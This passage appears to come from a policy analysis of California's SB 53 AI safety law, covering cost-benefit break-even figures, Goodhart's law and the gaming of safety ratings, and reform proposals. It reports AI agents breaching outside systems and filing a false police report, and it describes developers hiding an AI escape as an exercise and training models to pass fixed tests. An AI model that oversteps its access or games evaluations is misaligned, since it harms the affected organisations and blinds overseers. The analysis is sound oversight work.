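so the necessary cut is $50 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The table gives the cut for other costs and losses.

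| Yearly cost of the regime | $1 billion disaster | $10 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $50 million | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| $200 million | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |

A law can cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points only if the disaster would otherwise happen at least once every 20 years on average. If the yearly chance is 3 percent, even a perfect law costing $50 million a year can't pay for itself by preventing $1 billion disasters alone. In the earlier worked example, a better response to runaway agents cut the yearly chance by 0.6 points. A law that achieved this for $50 million a year would break even if the disaster cost about $8.3 billion.

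Counting deaths changes the answer a great deal. If we assume that a government values each life saved at $10 million, a disaster that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. The regime then needs to cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by only 1 in 20,000, which is too small a change to measure.

The break-even calculation also leaves out several things that could matter more than the compliance budget. On the benefit side, it omits the smaller harms that the same safeguards prevent and the value of what a government learns from disclosures. On the cost side, it omits delays to useful products and the loss when a nervous developer refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's questions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. If a law had required the pause, the lost time might have cost more than a year of paperwork.

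Strict rules could also reduce competition, according to Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI can afford extra staff, monitoring and committees more easily than a newcomer can, so such rules could protect established companies. SB 53's revenue threshold limits this problem. A law that covered more companies would need its own estimate of the effect on competition.

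Finally, a rating counts only the effect and cost that a law adds. Three states require frameworks from the same companies, so crediting each state with the full benefit would count that benefit three times.

### When a good rating is worth money

Ratings change behaviour once somebody rewards good ones. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in banking tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to aim for it.

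Suppose insurers charge AI developers less for a good safety rating, and the rating depends on a fixed set of 100 dangerous questions. One model answers 20 of them. Its developer trains it to refuse those questions, and the number falls to 2. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the model still answers 18. The rating has improved by 18 points, but the model's behaviour on unseen questions has improved by only 2.

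Developers can game other measures in other ways. Besides testing less or refusing harmless questions, a developer can describe a real escape as part of an exercise. If the rating depends on how fast staff respond to alerts, the developer can raise the threshold that triggers an alert.

Evaluators can reduce this problem in several ways, each with a drawback. They can change the questions every year. In the first year of the example, the gap between 2 answers on the old questions and 18 on the new ones would have revealed the special training. But new questions make results harder to compare across years, so the evaluator should also run last year's model on this year's questions.

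Unannounced checks make it harder to prepare for the inspector, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose inspectors recheck one result in five and catch every false result they recheck. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for a single false result is at most $200,000. A developer that could gain more than that by releasing a model a few weeks early would still have a reason to cheat.

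The rater also needs income that doesn't depend on the company, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. California has passed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A registry won't be enough if developers still choose their own auditors.

Published data let outsiders recalculate a rating and notice when a definition has changed. Evaluators can't put dangerous questions online while using them, but they can publish many of the others after retiring them.

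Governments can game ratings too. California's governor wants SB 53 to look successful, and the office that collects incident reports under the law answers to the governor. Someone outside that chain of command should fill in the rating sheet, just as an outsider, New York's state comptroller, audited New York City's enforcement of its hiring law.

### Which reforms would produce evidence about harm

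On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published Ziosi and colleagues' report on how to implement the law. The state released its own recommendations eight days later, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The State Assembly has begun "outcomes reviews" of laws in force, which the Office of Speaker Robert Rivas (2026) lists in a public tracker.

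| Proposal | Evidence it could produce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Records of agents that threaten outside systems before a model's release | Harms that don't involve confidential information |
| Carnegie report | Fuller incident reports and better assessments | No direct count of harm prevented |
| State recommendations | Independent safeguard tests against common standards, and more incident reports | No comparison group if every duty starts at once |
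| Outcomes reviews | Testimony from the people a law was meant to help | No AI safety law in the first group |

OpenAI wants developers to monitor unreleased models for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" matters most, because it would cover near misses that SB 53's current wording excludes. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusion into the Australian health database would probably qualify. The false report to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't, since the agent apparently had no security control to bypass. It is unclear whether the case involving Georgia's vote counts would qualify, because the information behind the paywall may not have been confidential.

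Monitoring also yields public evidence only if the developer must report what it finds. OpenAI hasn't said whether it will monitor its models during training if the law isn't amended. If it would, the amendment would mainly affect its competitors, so an evaluator should look for the effect there.

OpenAI opposed SB 53's stricter predecessor and backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, so some suspicion of its motives is fair. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. But a self-interested proposal can still produce useful data. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI would help write the definition the state later uses to judge it.

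In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so these ideas may have some influence there. They would give the state better information for judging later laws, but they wouldn't by themselves show whether SB 53 prevented any harm.

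The state's recommendations go furthest. The state, instead of each company, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Every developer would then face the same test, which would end disputes over what a company's own wording means, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The results could give evaluators their first comparable figures on whether safeguards work. As in Gujarat, much would depend on who chose and paid the testers.

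The recommendations also include an emergency power to shut down dangerous models and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. These powers might prevent more harm than any test, but there would be little evidence of it, because nobody could observe what a model would have done if the state hadn't stopped it. The state could at least run drills to find out whether a shutdown order works and how long it takes.

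Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Moving quickly would make the law harder to evaluate if its new duties began before anyone had recorded a baseline. The law could first require developers to count their 2026 incidents under the new definitions, then phase in the independent tests company by company, in random order.

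The outcomes reviews are the cheapest of the four and could start immediately. In 2026, fifteen Assembly members examined laws on subjects such as housing, foster care and wage theft. When they reviewed a 2025 law that gave mortgage relief to survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires, survivors said that banks had refused them the relief the law required, which a count of the banks' written policies might have missed.

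SB 53 would also be eligible for this kind of review. The Assembly reviewed two laws from 2025, so SB 53 isn't too new, and it reviewed a Senate bill, so SB 53's origin in the Senate doesn't rule it out. Bauer-Kahan took part by reviewing a law on California's crisis line. One weakness is that members review laws they wrote or championed. Another is that hearings attract people with a grievance or an interest, so they can reveal failures more easily than they can show how common those failures are. Members reviewing SB 53 could hear from Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems AI agents entered. These organisations could say when they learned of the intrusion, whether the developer or their own staff discovered it, and whether any report to the state would have reached them in time to help.
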